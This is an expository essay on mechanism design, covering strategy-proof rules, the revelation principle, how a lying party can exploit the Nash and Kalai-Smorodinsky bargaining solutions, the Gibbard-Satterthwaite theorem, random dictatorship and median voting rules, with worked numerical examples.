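# Getting agents to disclose their values truthfully when some of them lie: strategy-proof mechanisms, their limits, and cheap talk in negotiation

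## The task and the terms it needs

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how a group can make a good joint decision when each member has relevant private information and may lie about it. In the standard problem, several parties must decide something together, such as whether to drain a shared field, who gets an object and at what price, or how to split the cost of a repair. The best choice depends on how much each party values the possible outcomes, and only the party itself knows that. So someone asks each party for its values, and a rule turns the answers into a decision.

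A ruthless agent says whatever gets it the best outcome. When the other parties ask what it values, it gives the numbers that serve it best. When they ask whether those numbers are true, it says yes and adds that it is an honest agent. An honest agent, one that reports its values truthfully even when a lie would get it a better outcome, gives the same assurance. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, because anyone can make them without penalty, they bind nobody, and nobody can check them. The designer of the procedure usually cannot choose who takes part but can choose the rule, and under some rules a ruthless agent reports its true values because no lie would get it a better outcome.

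### Why a question about values invites lies

If everyone's values were public, the planner would already know which outcomes to pick, as Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979) observed in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*. When the planner has to ask for those values, the parties may have a reason to lie, because they can see how their answers will affect the outcome.

Whether agents overstate or understate their values depends on the rule. People who will share the cost of a bridge in proportion to their stated interest in it have a reason to understate that interest. The economist Paul Samuelson made this point in 1954, writing that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" (quoted by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences in *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007). Sellers, by contrast, overstate how much they value what they are selling.

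*The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), the academy's summary for the general public, uses the sale of a piano as an example. Erika owns the piano and Peter might buy it. Each names a price, and if his is higher than hers, they trade at the price halfway between. If both named their true values, the piano would change hands exactly when Peter values it more. But Erika does better by naming slightly more than her true value. She loses only the sales in which Peter's offer is barely above her value, which would have earned her almost nothing, and she gets a better price in all the others. Peter has a similar reason to name slightly less than his true value. So each benefits from exaggerating a little, even if they know only a rough range for the other's value.

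### Utility functions, private information, mechanisms and reports

A party's utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the party likes better. The usual notation, as in the dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design*, is u_i(θ_i, o), the utility of party i from outcome o when its "type" is θ_i. The type is the party's private information. In the sale of a single object, it may be just one number, the object's value to that bidder. Even if everyone knows the general form of the function (a bidder who wins gets the value of the object, and a bidder who loses gets zero), they can't compute the utility without knowing the type. Where money changes hands, the standard assumption is that party i's payment π_i is subtracted from its utility, leaving u_i(θ_i, o) − π_i.

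This covers what a party knows about its own tastes. It does not cover private facts that change what the object is worth to others, such as a seller's knowledge that a painting is a forgery.

A mechanism is a rule, fixed in advance, that turns the parties' messages into a decision and sometimes payments. The definition goes back to Leonid Hurwicz in 1960 and is broad enough to cover an auction, a vote or a month of haggling under agreed procedures. In a direct mechanism, each party reports its own type, truthfully or not.

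### Two standards of truthfulness

Call a mechanism strategy-proof if a truthful report is best for every party whatever the others report. Write r for the others' reports and θ′_i for a lie by party i. The condition is

u_i(θ_i, o(θ_i, r)) − π_i(θ_i, r) ≥ u_i(θ_i, o(θ′_i, r)) − π_i(θ′_i, r)

for every party, every true type, every lie and every r. A mechanism is truthful in equilibrium if the same inequality holds on average, where party i assumes that the others report truthfully and weighs their possible types by its own beliefs. Any strategy-proof mechanism passes this weaker test too, since something that holds in every case also holds on average.

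An example from Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), shows how the two differ. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at either $20 or $100. Each value is equally likely, and each trader knows only their own. Trade benefits both except when the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer reports the higher one, sets the price halfway between the two reports.

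Suppose a seller values an item at $0 and faces an honest buyer whose value is equally likely to be $20 or $100. If the seller tells the truth, the price is $10 or $50, for an average of $30. Claiming $80 loses the sale to the $20 buyer but raises the price to $90 for the $100 buyer, for an average of $45. The seller earns more by lying even when the buyer is honest, so the halfway rule fails even the weaker standard.

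Myerson repairs it by making the claim of reluctance less attractive. Let q be the probability of trade when exactly one of the two reports the eager value ($0 for the seller, $100 for the buyer), and let y be the profit that the eager trader then makes. The $0 seller expects ½qy + ½·50 from the truth and ½q(100 − y) from lying, so honesty requires q ≤ 25/(50 − y). A buyer with value $20 will not pay more than $20, which requires y ≤ 20. The most trade these limits allow comes at y = 20 and q = 5/6:

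| Seller reports | Buyer reports $20 | Buyer reports $100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $80 | no trade | trade with probability 5/6, at $80 |
| $0 | trade with probability 5/6, at $20 | trade for certain, at $50 |

A $0 seller now expects $33.33 from the truth and $33.33 from the lie. Since lying gains nothing, the rule is truthful in equilibrium. (The $33.33 is an information rent, a gain that the rule must leave to this seller so that lying does not pay.)

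Myerson's rule is not strategy-proof, though. If the seller learns before reporting that the buyer has reported $100, an honest report earns the seller $50, while claiming $80 gives a 5/6 chance of receiving $80, worth $66.67 on average. The rule works only if each trader reports to the mediator separately, without knowing what the other reported.

It also works only if they hold the right beliefs. A seller whose value is $0 and who thinks there is a 60% chance, rather than a 50% chance, that the buyer's value is $100 expects $36.67 from honesty and $40 from lying. This is the main drawback of the weaker standard. Brown University's lecture notes *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) explicitly make the usual assumption that the players and the designer all know the probabilities from which everyone's types come. Dasgupta and colleagues were wary of this assumption because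 a planner rarely knows what the parties believe about each other. A strategy-proof mechanism requires the planner to assume only that the parties are self-interested.

Strategy-proof rules exist for these two traders as well. The mediator could fix the price at $90 in advance and let each trader accept or refuse it, so that nothing either says can change the price. But they would trade only when the buyer's value is $100, which is half the time. Under Myerson's rule they trade two thirds of the time, and trade would benefit both three quarters of the time.

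### The revelation principle

The halfway rule tempts the seller to lie, but we can still predict what the traders will do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In one equilibrium of the halfway rule, the seller always claims $80 and the buyer tells the truth. A buyer whose value is $100 makes $10 by admitting it and nothing by pretending otherwise, so a sale takes place at $90 whenever the buyer's value is $100. The fixed price of $90 gives the same result without giving anyone a reason to lie.

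This is an instance of a general theorem, the revelation principle. If any procedure achieves an outcome in equilibrium with self-interested agents, then some direct mechanism achieves the same outcome with truth as an optimal report.

The proof starts with an equilibrium of any procedure, however many rounds of offers and walkouts it has. Each party has a strategy, a plan for what to do given the values it turns out to have. A mediator now asks each party in confidence for its values, works out what that party's strategy would have done with them, plays all the strategies against each other under the old rules, and carries out the result. If a party could gain by giving the mediator false values, it could have gained in the old procedure by behaving as if it had those values, so the old strategies would not have been an equilibrium. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and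 Satterthwaite, 1983) makes this argument.

The new mechanism has the same kind of equilibrium as the old one. It is strategy-proof if each old strategy was best whatever the others did, and truthful in equilibrium if each was best only on average. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) gave the first version of this result and also showed that every significant voting system without an element of chance is open to strategic misreporting. Several economists independently extended the result over the following years.

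Designers seldom run the mediator's procedure literally. The principle is useful mainly for proving that a goal is impossible. Truthful direct mechanisms are easier to analyze than the set of all conceivable procedures, which has no useful structure, because they can be described by a list of inequalities. If no mechanism that satisfies those inequalities achieves a goal, then no auction, negotiation protocol or sequence of questions achieves it in equilibrium either. In Myerson's example, the repaired rule misses a worthwhile trade with probability 1/12. He could conclude, without examining any other plan, that no equilibrium of any mediation plan has a lower probability of missing one.

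The theorem guarantees only that truthful reporting is one equilibrium of the new mechanism. Dasgupta and colleagues warned that there may be others, with untruthful reports and bad outcomes. The theorem also assumes that the parties can work out their best strategies in the old procedure, an assumption the dissertation chapter describes as often untenable when the choices are complex. The parties must also trust the mediator, and they must all be self-interested, because the principle can fail when some agents are honest.

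### Efficiency, voluntary participation and budget balance

Truthful reports are meant to help a rule make good decisions, but a rule can secure them and still decide badly. For example, a rule that ignores all reports is strategy-proof. Designers therefore ask for three more things.

An outcome is efficient if no other feasible outcome makes one party better off without making another worse off. Where payments are possible, the efficient outcome is the one with the largest total value. Participation is voluntary if no party expects to do worse by taking part than at the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if no deal is made. Each party usually makes this comparison when it knows its own values but not the others'. Budget balance means that the payments among the parties sum to zero, so no money is added from outside or thrown away. If the parties are buying something together,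 their payments must add up to its cost.

These conflict, as *Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post by badger (2014), shows with a small example. Jack and Jill share a house, and painting a room costs $300. Each values the painted room at between $0 and $300. Suppose they paint whenever their reported values add up to at least $300, and each then pays $300 minus the other's report. Jack's gain from painting is his own value plus Jill's report minus $300. He wants the room painted exactly when a truthful report from him would get it painted, so he can't gain by lying, and neither can Jill. The decision is always efficient, but their payments can fall short of the cost by as much as $300, which someone outside the house would have to cover.

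They could add $150 to each person's bill whether or not they paint. This removes the shortfall, and telling the truth remains optimal because nobody's report affects the extra charge. But if Jill does not care about the walls, she now expects to pay $150 for an unpainted room and would rather not take part. The rule also usually collects more money than is needed.

Jack and Jill could instead agree to paint only if each reports a value above $150, and to split the bill equally. This rule is strategy-proof, their payments cover the bill exactly, and neither loses by taking part. But it leaves the room unpainted when it is worth $120 to Jack and $290 to Jill. According to badger, no strategy-proof rule does better for them on average while covering the bill and leaving neither worse off. For a buyer and a seller with uncertain, overlapping ranges of values, Myerson and Satterthwaite proved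 that no mechanism can combine even the weaker standard of truthfulness with efficiency, a balanced budget and voluntary participation.

### What a designer has to settle first

If the parties can pay each other, a rule can charge a party for the effect of its report, as the painting rules did. Without payments, a rule can influence what the parties report only through the outcome it chooses, and the limits Gibbard found on voting rules apply. Negotiators without payments may also use a bargaining solution, a formula that uses the parties' utility functions and the disagreement point to pick an outcome, but it still relies on the parties to report those utility functions.

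Whether agents are free to walk away can matter more than any refinement of the rule. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a result by George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite: when participation is voluntary and a shared project needs unanimous consent, the probability of funding it tends to zero as the number of parties grows. English villages decided to enclose fields and drain marshes much earlier than French ones, and the academy thinks this is arguably because only the French villages required unanimity.

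The number of issues matters because a party with only one issue at stake can call it vital without giving anything up. With twenty issues, a rule can limit how many each party calls vital.

A claim that someone can check, now or later, is not cheap talk, and the designer can penalize an agent for making a false one.

Finally, the designer needs an estimate of how likely each agent is to be honest, and that estimate can't depend on what the agents say about themselves. In a comment under the housemates post, badger considered asking each agent whether it is helpful or strategic, but saw that those who admitted to being helpful would get less. A ruthless agent will claim whichever label gets it a better outcome.

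## Measuring how much a liar can gain from a bargaining rule

A designer who can't tell whether an agent is honest can still work out how much it could gain by lying. The simplest way is to assume the worst case, in which one party is honest and the other knows the honest party's values exactly and can claim any values for itself. The designer finds the best outcome the liar can get and compares it with what it would get by telling the truth. If lying never gets a better outcome, whichever party lies, the rule is strategy-proof. The best-known bargaining solutions fail this test about as badly as a rule can.

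### Two bargaining solutions

John Nash's solution, from 1950, picks the outcome o that maximizes

(u₁(o) − d₁) × (u₂(o) − d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the two parties' utilities at the disagreement point. Only outcomes that leave neither party below that point count. An outcome may be a lottery, such as a coin toss for the whole prize, and each party then values it at its average utility. Because the formula multiplies the gains, doubling every number in one party's utility function makes no difference to which outcome wins. This is convenient, since two people's utilities have no common unit.

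Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. It rescales each party's utility so that disagreement scores 0 and the best agreement that party could hope for scores 1, then picks the efficient outcome at which both parties have the same score (Rausser and Simon, 2016, *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*).

Suppose two parties are dividing a pie and each gets nothing if they disagree. Each has a linear utility function, so twice the share is worth twice as much. If one party gets a share s and the other gets 1 − s, the product s(1 − s) is largest at s = ½, which is also where the two shares are equal. Both solutions therefore give honest parties half each.

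### What the liar can reach

A liar who knows its partner's values gets whichever outcome it likes best among those the rule could pick given the partner's honest report. With that report fixed, the rule produces an outcome for each utility function the liar might claim. These outcomes form a menu, and the liar claims a utility function that leads to its favorite.

Some menus give a party no reason to lie. Under the fixed price of $90 in Myerson's example, the seller's menu has two items, a sale and no sale, and an honest answer already gets the seller the better one. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are exploitable because their menus are long. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that under either solution the liar can obtain any outcome, lotteries aside, that both parties truly prefer to disagreement. The liar lowers its claimed utility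 for every other such outcome until it appears to prefer no deal to any of them. The rule then has to pick the one acceptable outcome left. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the liar must also adjust its claims so that its chosen outcome looks equally good for both sides.

Fixing the disagreement point from outside, so that nobody's report can move it, doesn't help, because the liar can gain without moving it. The honest party keeps the protection the disagreement point gives, but in the worst case it gets almost nothing more. Armstrong also devised his own solution, which lets one party fall below the disagreement point if the combined gain is large enough. That gives the liar even more outcomes to choose from, and the honest party can end up worse off than if it had refused to negotiate.

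### Taking 99% of the pie

In the pie example, the liar claims that any share below 99% is worse for it than no deal, and that all shares from 99% up are equally good. If lotteries are not allowed, the only deals left give the liar at least 99%. Since the liar claims to value these deals equally, the Nash product is largest when the honest party gets as much as possible, which is 1%. The liar therefore gets 99% of the pie instead of 50%, and the outcome is still efficient.

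Lotteries make the lie harder, because a small chance of the whole pie is worth a lot to someone who would otherwise get 1%. Say the liar claims a gain of 1 from a 99% share and a loss of L from anything smaller. Consider a lottery that gives the honest party the whole pie with probability q and otherwise gives the liar its 99%. The Nash product is

(1 − q(1 + L)) × (0.01 + 0.99q).

Its slope at q = 0 is 0.99 − 0.01(1 + L), which is positive whenever L is below 98. So unless the claimed loss is at least 98 times the claimed gain, the rule picks a lottery that sometimes leaves the liar with nothing.

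| Claimed loss, as a multiple of the claimed gain | Chance that the honest party gets the whole pie | Liar's average share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24% | 75% |
| 10 | 4% | 95% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 98.5% |
| 98 or more | none | 99% |

Even a clumsy lie therefore gains the liar a lot, and the perfect lie doesn't have to sound extravagant. A liar who reports a linear utility function that breaks even at a 98% share is claiming exactly this ratio (a loss of 98 from getting nothing, a gain of 1 from getting 99%). Both solutions then split the remaining 2% evenly, so the liar gets 99%. A haggling seller does the same thing by naming a reservation price just under what the buyer can pay.

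Armstrong points out that if both parties lie like this, they usually end up at the disagreement point. Two parties who each insist on 99% of the pie get none of it. This isn't an equilibrium, because a party that expects the other to insist on 99% does better by accepting 1%. The first party to make its claim credible therefore has the advantage.

### When only attitudes to risk are private

Often nobody would believe a party that claimed half a pie was worse than nothing, because everyone knows that it prefers more pie to less and gets none without a deal. But it can still misstate its attitude to risk, which the curvature of its utility function describes. A risk-averse person whose utility from a share s is √s values half the pie at 0.71 and a coin toss for the whole pie at only 0.5. Someone with a linear utility function is indifferent between the two.

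This matters because a risk-averse party gets less from both solutions. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that if one party becomes more risk-averse in this sense, its opponent does better under the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions alike. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, has an example that comes down to dividing a pie between a party with utility √s and one with a linear utility function. The Nash solution gives the first a third and the second two thirds. To see why, start from an even split and move one percentage point of the pie to the second party. Its utility rises by 2%, while the first party's falls by only about 1%, so the product goes up, and it keeps going up until the first party is down to a third. (The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is a little kinder and leaves it 38%.)

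So the risk-averse party should hide its caution. If it claims a linear utility function, it gets half.

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied bargaining over a single good when both parties can misreport their utility functions. Under the Nash solution, each party's best report is the least risk-averse one allowed, whatever the other reports. If the rules admit only risk-averse or risk-neutral reports, both parties claim to be risk-neutral and the good is divided equally. One reason for the equal split is that the Nash solution always gives each party at least half of its maximum reported utility. A party that reports a linear utility function therefore gets at least half of the good, so when both parties do this, each gets exactly half.

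This result is mild compared with the 99% lie. The outcome is efficient, and a party that claims to be risk-neutral is safe from the other's lies. But it is no longer the outcome the Nash solution was supposed to produce. Differences in risk attitude no longer affect the division, and the more risk-averse party gains because its greater risk aversion would have reduced its share.

The result also depends on the ban on risk-loving reports. Gómez lifts the ban because he sees no reason why a party willing to lie about its utility function would stop at risk neutrality. In his version, if the two reports together leave no well-behaved bargaining problem, a coin toss decides who gets everything. There is then no single best report. Any efficient division can be an equilibrium as long as each party truly likes it at least as much as the coin toss. In his example, this means that the risk-averse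 party gets anything from a quarter to a half. A party that can commit first chooses among these divisions. There are also equilibria in which both parties claim too much and the coin toss takes place, an outcome that the risk-averse party in particular would accept a smaller share to avoid.

A liar may sometimes do better by exaggerating its risk aversion than by understating it. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, Roth and Rothblum (1982) considered agreements that might turn out worse for a party than no agreement, as a joint business venture might. A more risk-averse party needs better terms before it will sign such an agreement, and the Nash solution may give it those terms.

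Rausser and Simon found that even for riskless agreements, the usual result that risk aversion weakens a bargainer is fragile. Under the Nash solution, aversion to risks that involve bad outcomes, above all a breakdown of the talks, weakens a party, but aversion to gambles among good outcomes does not. For example, a party that would never stake half the pie for a chance at more, but is neutral about gambles between nothing and half, still gets half against a risk-neutral opponent. Rausser and Simon also show that for any given bargainer there is a tougher one who is more averse to almost every gamble, except those that risk breakdown or something nearly as bad. A ruthless agent who understands this will try to appear unafraid of walking away rather than adventurous in general.

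### When both sides distort their values for several goods

When there is more than one good, a party can also lie about which goods it wants. Suppose Jack and Jill each own half of a stock of wine and half of a stock of cheese. Jack values all the wine at 3 and all the cheese at 1, while Jill values all the wine at 1 and all the cheese at 3. Each starts with goods they value at 2. If Jack takes all the wine and Jill takes all the cheese, each ends up with goods they value at 3.

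If Jill is honest and Jack lies, he can leave her with a little over two thirds of the cheese, which is worth barely more to her than the half of everything she started with. He gets all the wine and almost a third of the cheese, which together are worth about 3.33 to him.

Now suppose that Jill lies too and claims to value the two stocks equally. Any rule that respects the disagreement point must leave her with at least as much, by her claimed values, as she started with. Jack can then get all the wine only by giving up all the cheese, and no lie gets him anything he would like better. Jill ends up with 3, so lying protects her from Jack's lie, which telling the truth didn't do.

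If Jack also claims to value the stocks equally, neither can gain by changing their report. All one-for-one exchanges of wine for cheese are then equally good under the rule, so it needs a tie-breaker. In models of this kind, the parties propose how to break the tie, and both propose the exchange they really want.

*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) showed that this works for two parties dividing any number of goods, under a class of bargaining solutions that includes the two above. When both parties can misreport their utilities, every allocation produced by a market with equal incomes is an equilibrium outcome. In such a market, each party gets the same budget and buys the bundle it truly likes best at posted prices, which are set so that the purchases exactly use up the goods. Neither party may plan to buy more of a good than exists. In the example, the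 equilibrium reports match the price ratio. The two stocks have the same price, so each party claims to value them equally.

Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extended this to parties who start with unequal holdings, and to more than two parties if everyone prefers having some of every good to going without any one of them. He found that when the parties report linear utilities in equilibrium, the allocation is always one that a market would have produced from their true values, provided the solution is efficient and leaves nobody below the disagreement point, judged by the reports. So a designer who expects everyone to lie gains little by debating whether Nash's formula or Kalai and Smorodinsky's is fairer, because the equilibria with linear reports lead to the same allocations under both. Sobel (1998), in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*,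 found that a solution that adds up the parties' rescaled utilities behaves much the same way, and gave conditions under which the market allocations are the only outcomes of equilibria without randomized reports.

These results are encouraging, but they show only that good equilibria exist, and the parties still have to find one. Kıbrıs warns that manipulation can also lead to inefficient outcomes, and nobody has fully described the equilibria with nonlinear reports. He suggests that a planner could accept only linear reports, which removes the other equilibria in an exchange of private goods.

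Lying can do more harm when people share a project. Suppose that painting a room costs $300 and is worth $210 to Jack and $210 to Jill, but each claims it is worth only $60. If the rule charges no one more than their reported value, Jill pays at most $60, so Jack would have to pay at least $240 to get the room painted. That is more than it is worth to him, and the same is true for Jill if Jack reports $60. Neither can gain by changing their report alone, so the room stays unpainted even though painting it is worth $420 to them together. Kıbrıs constructs equilibria of this kind for shared goods, even with linear reports and a rule whose outcome varies smoothly with them.

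### Four ways to limit the damage

Given Armstrong's result, an honest party, or a designer who wants to protect one, has four options. The first is to use a rule with a shorter menu. A shop does this when it posts a price and refuses to haggle, and so do parties who draw lots for who decides everything. The drawback is missed deals, as with the fixed price in Myerson's example.

A second option is to find out what the other party really values from its past choices, its reactions or, if it is a computer program, its code, and to refuse to deal with anyone whose values remain unclear. This takes effort and loses deals with honest parties who can't prove their values. Even an imperfect estimate helps. When two parties with linear utilities split a pie under the Nash solution, a liar gains half a percentage point of the pie for each point by which it overstates its break-even share. An estimate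 that leaves room to exaggerate by ten points therefore limits the liar's gain to five.

An honest party can also hide its values from the liar and report them only to a mediator. Suppose the honest party has an outside offer worth anything from nothing to the whole pie, with all values equally likely, while the liar has no outside offer and can misstate only its break-even share. A liar who knew the offer would take practically everything above it, which averages half a pie. A liar who doesn't know the offer must weigh a better split against the risk of losing the deal. Its best claim is a break-even share of one third, which earns it a third of a pie on average, compared with a quarter for telling the truth. The honest party then gains an average of 11% of a pie above its outside offer, compared with next to nothing against the informed liar and 25% against an honest partner. A third of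 the worthwhile deals fall through, but these have the smallest gains and account for only about 11% of the total possible gains.

The fourth option is to deal with many partners at once. If a liar must report the same false utility function to everybody, a lie that exploits one partner perfectly will make it ask too much of some partners and too little of others, much as if it didn't know their values. The parties can then no longer tailor each deal in private, and the protection fails if the liar can secretly make a different claim to each partner. Repeated dealings also help, because partners who discover they were cheated can become more skeptical or warn others.

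## Choosing a rule when no payments are possible

Voting rules give people a reason to lie, just as bargaining solutions do. Suppose three parties choose among four options by Borda scoring, which gives 3 points to each party's first choice, 2 to its second, 1 to its third and none to its last. Two of them rank the options A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D. If everyone is honest, A beats B by 8 points to 7. But if the third party falsely ranks A last, reporting B, C, D, A, then A loses two points and B wins 7 to 6.

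The other two can do the same to B by reporting A, C, D, B. If all three lie, A and C tie at 6 points each, and the tie-break may pick C, which all three like less than A.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

A better scoring system would not solve the problem, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in 1973 and 1975. Their theorem covers every rule under which the parties can submit any ranking of the options and the rankings determine a single winner without the use of chance. If such a rule is strategy-proof and at least three options can win, it is dictatorial, meaning that one particular party always gets its favorite among the options that can win.

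The proof for two parties, say Jack and Jill, uses the menus from the previous section. With Jack's ranking fixed, Jill's menu is the set of options she can bring about by varying her report. Under a strategy-proof rule, Jill gets her favorite item on the menu by reporting honestly, since otherwise she could get it by lying.

If both rank the same option first, it must win. Some pair of reports makes it win, and it must keep winning as Jack and Jill switch, one at a time, to rankings with that option on top. Otherwise, whoever had just switched could get their favorite by going back to the old report. So Jack's favorite is always on Jill's menu, because she can get it by ranking it first too.

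Jill's menu depends only on which option Jack ranks first. Suppose two of his possible rankings put X first, but Z is on her menu under only one of them. If Jill likes Z best and X second, the outcome is Z under that ranking and X under the other. If Jack truly held the ranking that leads to Z, he would report the other one to get X.

Now suppose Jack likes X best and Jill's menu contains X and Y but not Z. Let his ranking be X, Z, Y and hers Z, Y, X. Jill gets Y. But Jack prefers Z to Y, and if he had claimed to like Z best, Z would have won unanimously. A strategy-proof rule can't reward that lie, so Jill's menu must contain either Jack's favorite alone or every option.

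Jill's menu must also be of the same kind whatever Jack's favorite is. Suppose Jill can choose only X when Jack names X as his favorite, but can choose any option when he names Y. If Jack's true ranking is Y, X, Z and Jill likes Z best, he gets Z by telling the truth and X by claiming to like X best, so he would lie. Jill's menu must therefore always contain either only Jack's favorite, which makes Jack the dictator, or every option, which makes Jill the dictator.

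*A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) gives a proof for any number of parties. A group is "decisive" if its members can make any option win by all ranking it first. The group of all parties is decisive, and the paper shows that every decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step eventually leaves a single decisive party.

The theorem requires at least three possible winners because a majority vote between two options is strategy-proof, since a vote for an option either helps that option or makes no difference. The parties must also be able to hold any ranking, because the proof repeatedly chooses rankings for Jack and Jill under which one of them gains by lying. The theorem covers only strategy-proof rules, not rules that are merely truthful in equilibrium.

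Producing a full ranking, say of job applicants, instead of a single winner does not help much. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) assumed that each party wants the final ranking to disagree with its own on as few pairs of options as possible. He considered rules that treat all parties alike and rank one option above another whenever everyone does. None of these rules is strategy-proof when there are five or more options and an even number of parties, or four options and a number of parties divisible by four. Some are strategy-proof when there are three options or fewer. Lederer found the proof by computer, and a separate proof-checking program verified the theorem.

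### Deciding by lottery

The theorem does not cover rules that use chance. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that turn the parties' rankings into a probability of winning for each option. One such rule draws a ballot at random and picks its top option. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Both are strategy-proof, because a party's ballot matters under the first rule only if it is drawn, and under the second only for the choice between the two options drawn.

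Gibbard called these rules unattractive and proved that the alternatives are similar. Every strategy-proof rule of this kind is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either lets only one party affect the outcome or lets only two options win. When there are at least three options, the only such rule that never picks an option everyone likes less than another is random dictatorship. It draws one party, with probabilities fixed in advance, and carries out that party's first choice.

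This can be costly. Suppose two parties choose among three options:

| Option | Worth to the first party | Worth to the second party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 |
| Z | 8 | 8 |

A random dictator picks X or Y and never the compromise Z. With equal chances, each party gets 5 on average, and both would rather have Z. With unequal chances, both still prefer Z unless one of them has at least an 80% chance of being the dictator. Gibbard used this kind of example to show that if a strategy-proof rule must never choose a lottery when everyone prefers another, it has to make one party the dictator with certainty.

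Drawing two options from the hat does better here, giving each party 6 on average if a coin toss breaks ties. But even when both parties like X best, this rule leaves X out of the draw a third of the time.

With more parties, random dictatorship can miss a compromise that everyone would welcome. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give an example with 1,000 parties and 1,001 options. Each party has a different favorite and they all rank the remaining option second, but random dictatorship never picks that option.

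A ranking cannot show whether Z is worth 8 or 1, so a designer might ask for utilities instead. Suppose each party's favorite is worth 10 to it and its least favorite 0. If the parties have different favorites, the rule could pick the third option whenever both value it at 5 or more, and otherwise toss a coin between the two favorites. In the example, this rule gives both parties a utility of 8.

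But suppose the second party instead values Y at 10, X at 8 and Z at 0, and the first party's values stay the same. If the first party is honest, the rule tosses a coin between X and Y, which is worth 5 to the first party. If it claims that Z is its favorite and that X is worth 8 to it, X looks like the compromise and the rule picks it for certain, which gives the first party 10.

In an unpublished 1980 paper, Aanund Hylland proved that any such use of reported utilities fails. If there are at least three options, each party has a single favorite and may hold any utilities for the rest, and an option that is everyone's favorite always wins, then only random dictatorship is strategy-proof. Dutta and colleagues gave a simpler proof and found an exception. Hylland's theorem relies on parties who may value two options almost equally. When true values come in steps of a quarter of the favorite's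 value, a rule for two parties and three options can give an acceptable compromise a 20% chance of winning and still be strategy-proof. With steps of an eighth, the chance falls to 11%, and it approaches zero as the steps shrink. The lie just described limits this chance, because a party gives up less by telling it as its second choice gets closer in value to its first.

Random dictatorship also discloses very little, because each party names only its favorite and nobody learns what a compromise would have been worth. The parties must also commit to accepting the result before the draw. If they could reject options by claiming they were worse than no deal, a liar could reject everything except its own favorite. The same lie works against the Nash solution.

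If the dictator likes several options equally, a second draw can decide who chooses among them. This keeps the rule truthful, but *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, 2015) proves that no extension of random dictatorship to such cases is both strategy-proof and efficient.

### Restricting the preferences: the median rule

The compromise rule for X, Y and Z works if everyone already knows that the first party likes X best and Y least, and that the second party likes Y best and X least. Each party then reports only how much it values Z. The rule chooses only between Z and a coin toss worth 5, so neither party can gain by lying. A designer should therefore start from what is already known about the parties' preferences. Satterthwaite (2018) notes that no useful strategy-proof rule exists in general, but that useful ones exist for several economically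 important kinds of problem.

The best-known case is the choice of a single number, such as a tax rate or the position of a bus stop along a road. Each party has an ideal point and likes the outcome less as it moves away from that point in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

Suppose three parties have ideal points of 10, 40 and 90. If they all report truthfully, the median rule picks 40. The third party would like a higher number, but any report above 40 leaves the median unchanged, and any report below 40 lowers it. The first party would like a lower number but can't get one for the same reason, and the second party already has its ideal. As *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021) explains, a party can move the median only by reporting a point on the other side of it, which pushes the median away from that party's ideal.

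The mean of the three points is 46.7. If reports are unrestricted, the third party can move the mean wherever it likes, and it can raise it to 90 by reporting 220. If reports must lie between 0 and 100, it can still raise the mean to 50 by reporting 100. The others will respond, and in equilibrium the first party reports 0, the third reports 100, and the second reports 20 to bring the mean to 40.

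When three parties lie in this way, the outcome is always the median of five numbers: their three true ideal points and two fixed points at 33⅓ and 66⅔. A designer could make that median the rule and get the same outcome from honest reports, as the revelation principle implies.

Hervé Moulin, who studied such rules in 1980, called the fixed points phantom voters. According to *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* (2020), he proved that any efficient, strategy-proof rule that treats the n parties alike picks the median of their ideal points and n − 1 phantoms. With two parties there is one phantom, which serves as a default. If the default is 50, parties with ideal points of 10 and 90 get 50, while parties with ideal points of 60 and 90 get 60. The outcome moves away from the default only if both parties want it to move the same way, and then only as far as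 the party closer to the default wants.

The median rule's outcome doesn't depend on how strongly anyone feels. If the third party cares a hundred times as much as the others about missing its ideal, the outcome is still 40. A party can also gain by lying if preferences aren't single-peaked. Suppose the number is a construction budget, and the third party wants the building done properly or hardly at all, so it likes 90 best but prefers 10 to 40. By reporting 10 instead of 90, it moves the median from 40 to 10.

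When there are several issues, the parties can take the median on each one, provided that nobody's ideal on one issue depends on what happens on another. Without that condition the old problem returns. Lin Zhou proved in 1991 that if the possible outcomes span two or more dimensions, only dictatorships are strategy-proof. (Rules that limit how many issues a party can call vital take a different approach.)

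Another restriction is that the number of parties is odd and, whatever they report, some option beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Picking that option is strategy-proof, because a party that prefers Y to the winner already ranks Y higher, and Y still loses, so no lie can make Y beat the winner. Brandt (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, found little room to relax this condition. If the parties' preferences can vary much more widely, random dictatorships are the only strategy-proof rules under which every option can win.

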